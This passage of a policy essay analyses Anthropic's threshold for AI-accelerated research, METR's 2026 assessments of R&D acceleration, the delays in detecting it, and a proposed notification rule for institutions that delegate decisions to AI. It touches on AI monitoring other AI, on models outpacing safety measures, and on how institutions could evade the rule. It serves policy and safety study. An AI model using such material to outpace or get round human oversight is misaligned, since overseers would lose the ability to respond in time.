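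Lifland and colleagues also propose a limit that applies directly to delegation. Companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. A company knows when training ended before it gives the model any research to do, and the delay gives people time to study the model before relying on it. If AI progress doubled in speed, though, a nine-month-old model would be as far behind the newest one as an 18-month-old model used to be. The delay would then hold companies back more, giving them a stronger reason to evade it.

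### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic set a threshold for AI-accelerated research before the company expected to reach it. According to Zinner, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company "observe or expect" its models to be improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. For the second, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

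The company had to clarify what it meant by "doubling". An earlier version of the policy could have referred to progress in AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity, as Anthropic acknowledged when it revised the text. The difference is large. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that better methods are only one source of progress, alongside greater compute, so they would have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers' work is in turn only one input to better methods, because they also need compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of the researchers' work:

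increase in researchers' work = (2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times

Cotra then raises the estimate to around ten times, because ideas become harder to find as faster research uses up the easy ones. By the same reasoning, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up overall progress only about 1.2- to 1.3-fold. A company that used productivity as its measure would get an earlier but much weaker warning.

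These events followed in 2026:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | The company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
| 5 November | METR published its assessment |
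| 9 November | Anthropic said its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not by itself meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data, found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the benchmarks put the acceleration between 1.1-fold and 2.9-fold, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. It takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models (Chan and Huamani,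 *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

Anthropic may have crossed the threshold months before it said so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had done so by 15 July, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of that date was low. METR used the private version of Anthropic's report to calculate a 1.97-fold acceleration. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed the threshold. If it had, almost four months passed before the announcement, and at double speed the company would have made as much progress in that time as it previously made in nearly eight months.

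Some delay is unavoidable when a company relies on observation. Suppose its models normally gain 10 points a year on a capability index, each score is uncertain by 3 points, and the pace then doubles. The company can't be confident that the pace has changed until the extra gain reaches 6 points, twice the uncertainty, which takes just over seven months.

Because expectations counted, Anthropic could announce that it had met the threshold before its current models clearly showed this. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than results. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Public data also show the change later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress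 with a single jump, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

Better access doesn't solve every measurement problem. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. METR also said the company's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

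Meeting the threshold also has limited consequences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its own safety roadmap. Zinner describes one plan to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This could help people keep track of the work, but they would be relying on AI to monitor other AI systems.

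The threshold measures the speed of Anthropic's research, which could double while people still made every important decision, or stay the same while they made very few. Speed still matters because faster research leaves people less time to respond. The filing warns investors that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026).

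The case of AI companies therefore best supports the claim that people are less able to act when a warning comes late. But the people who respond don't have to be the ones losing control. An agency with ten caseworkers left can't quickly go back to making its own decisions, but a legislature can still give it money to hire more. A regulator can order an AI company to slow down even if the company's researchers no longer follow everything their agents do. Outsiders can intervene only if someone warns them in time, and only while they don't depend on the same systems.

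### What a notification rule for delegation could detect

Only the premise about many small choices holds as stated, and it makes control harder to measure without making every measure late. The premise that people become less able to respond is often true, but the speed varies. The other two premises fail for many institutions, because contracts and staffing plans have dates and managers can test control with drills. Measures of human control over a single institution therefore don't have to lag behind the irreversible loss of that control. The argument is much stronger for a whole economy, which has no common plan and can't be tested with a drill.

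A notification rule could use the dated decisions. It could require an institution to notify an authority before letting AI make or recommend more than 1,000 decisions a month about people, if the institution also planned to keep fewer than half the staff needed to make those decisions by hand. The notice would include the staffing plan, the time available for each case, and the contract terms on changing or ending the system. The benefits agency would have to send a notice in month 0, because it plans to keep 5% of its caseworkers.

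The rule would reveal some changes much better than others:

| Change | Would the notice reveal it? | What else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Planned cuts in trained staff | Yes, before they happen | Payroll records, to check the plan |
| A supplier's power to delay changes | Partly, from the contract | A drill in which officials order a small change |
| Ten systems that each handle 900 decisions a month | Only if the rule adds them together | A public register of systems |
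| Reviewers who approve everything | No | Cases with planted errors |
| Staff who use chatbots without permission | No | Audits and confidential surveys |
| A supplier that would refuse an unwelcome order | No | A second supplier or the agency's own staff |

Institutions could avoid the rule by planning to keep half their staff and then changing the plan. To prevent this, the rule would need to require a new notice whenever staffing fell below the limit. Lawmakers would also have to choose the numbers with little evidence, as they did with compute, so a notice should trigger only an inspection or a drill.

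The notices could also provide an early measure for the whole public sector. If 500 agencies each planned to cut 190 of their 200 caseworkers, the authority could add up the plans and report that 95,000 trained people were due to leave. It could do so years before most of them left, while the agencies could still change their plans.
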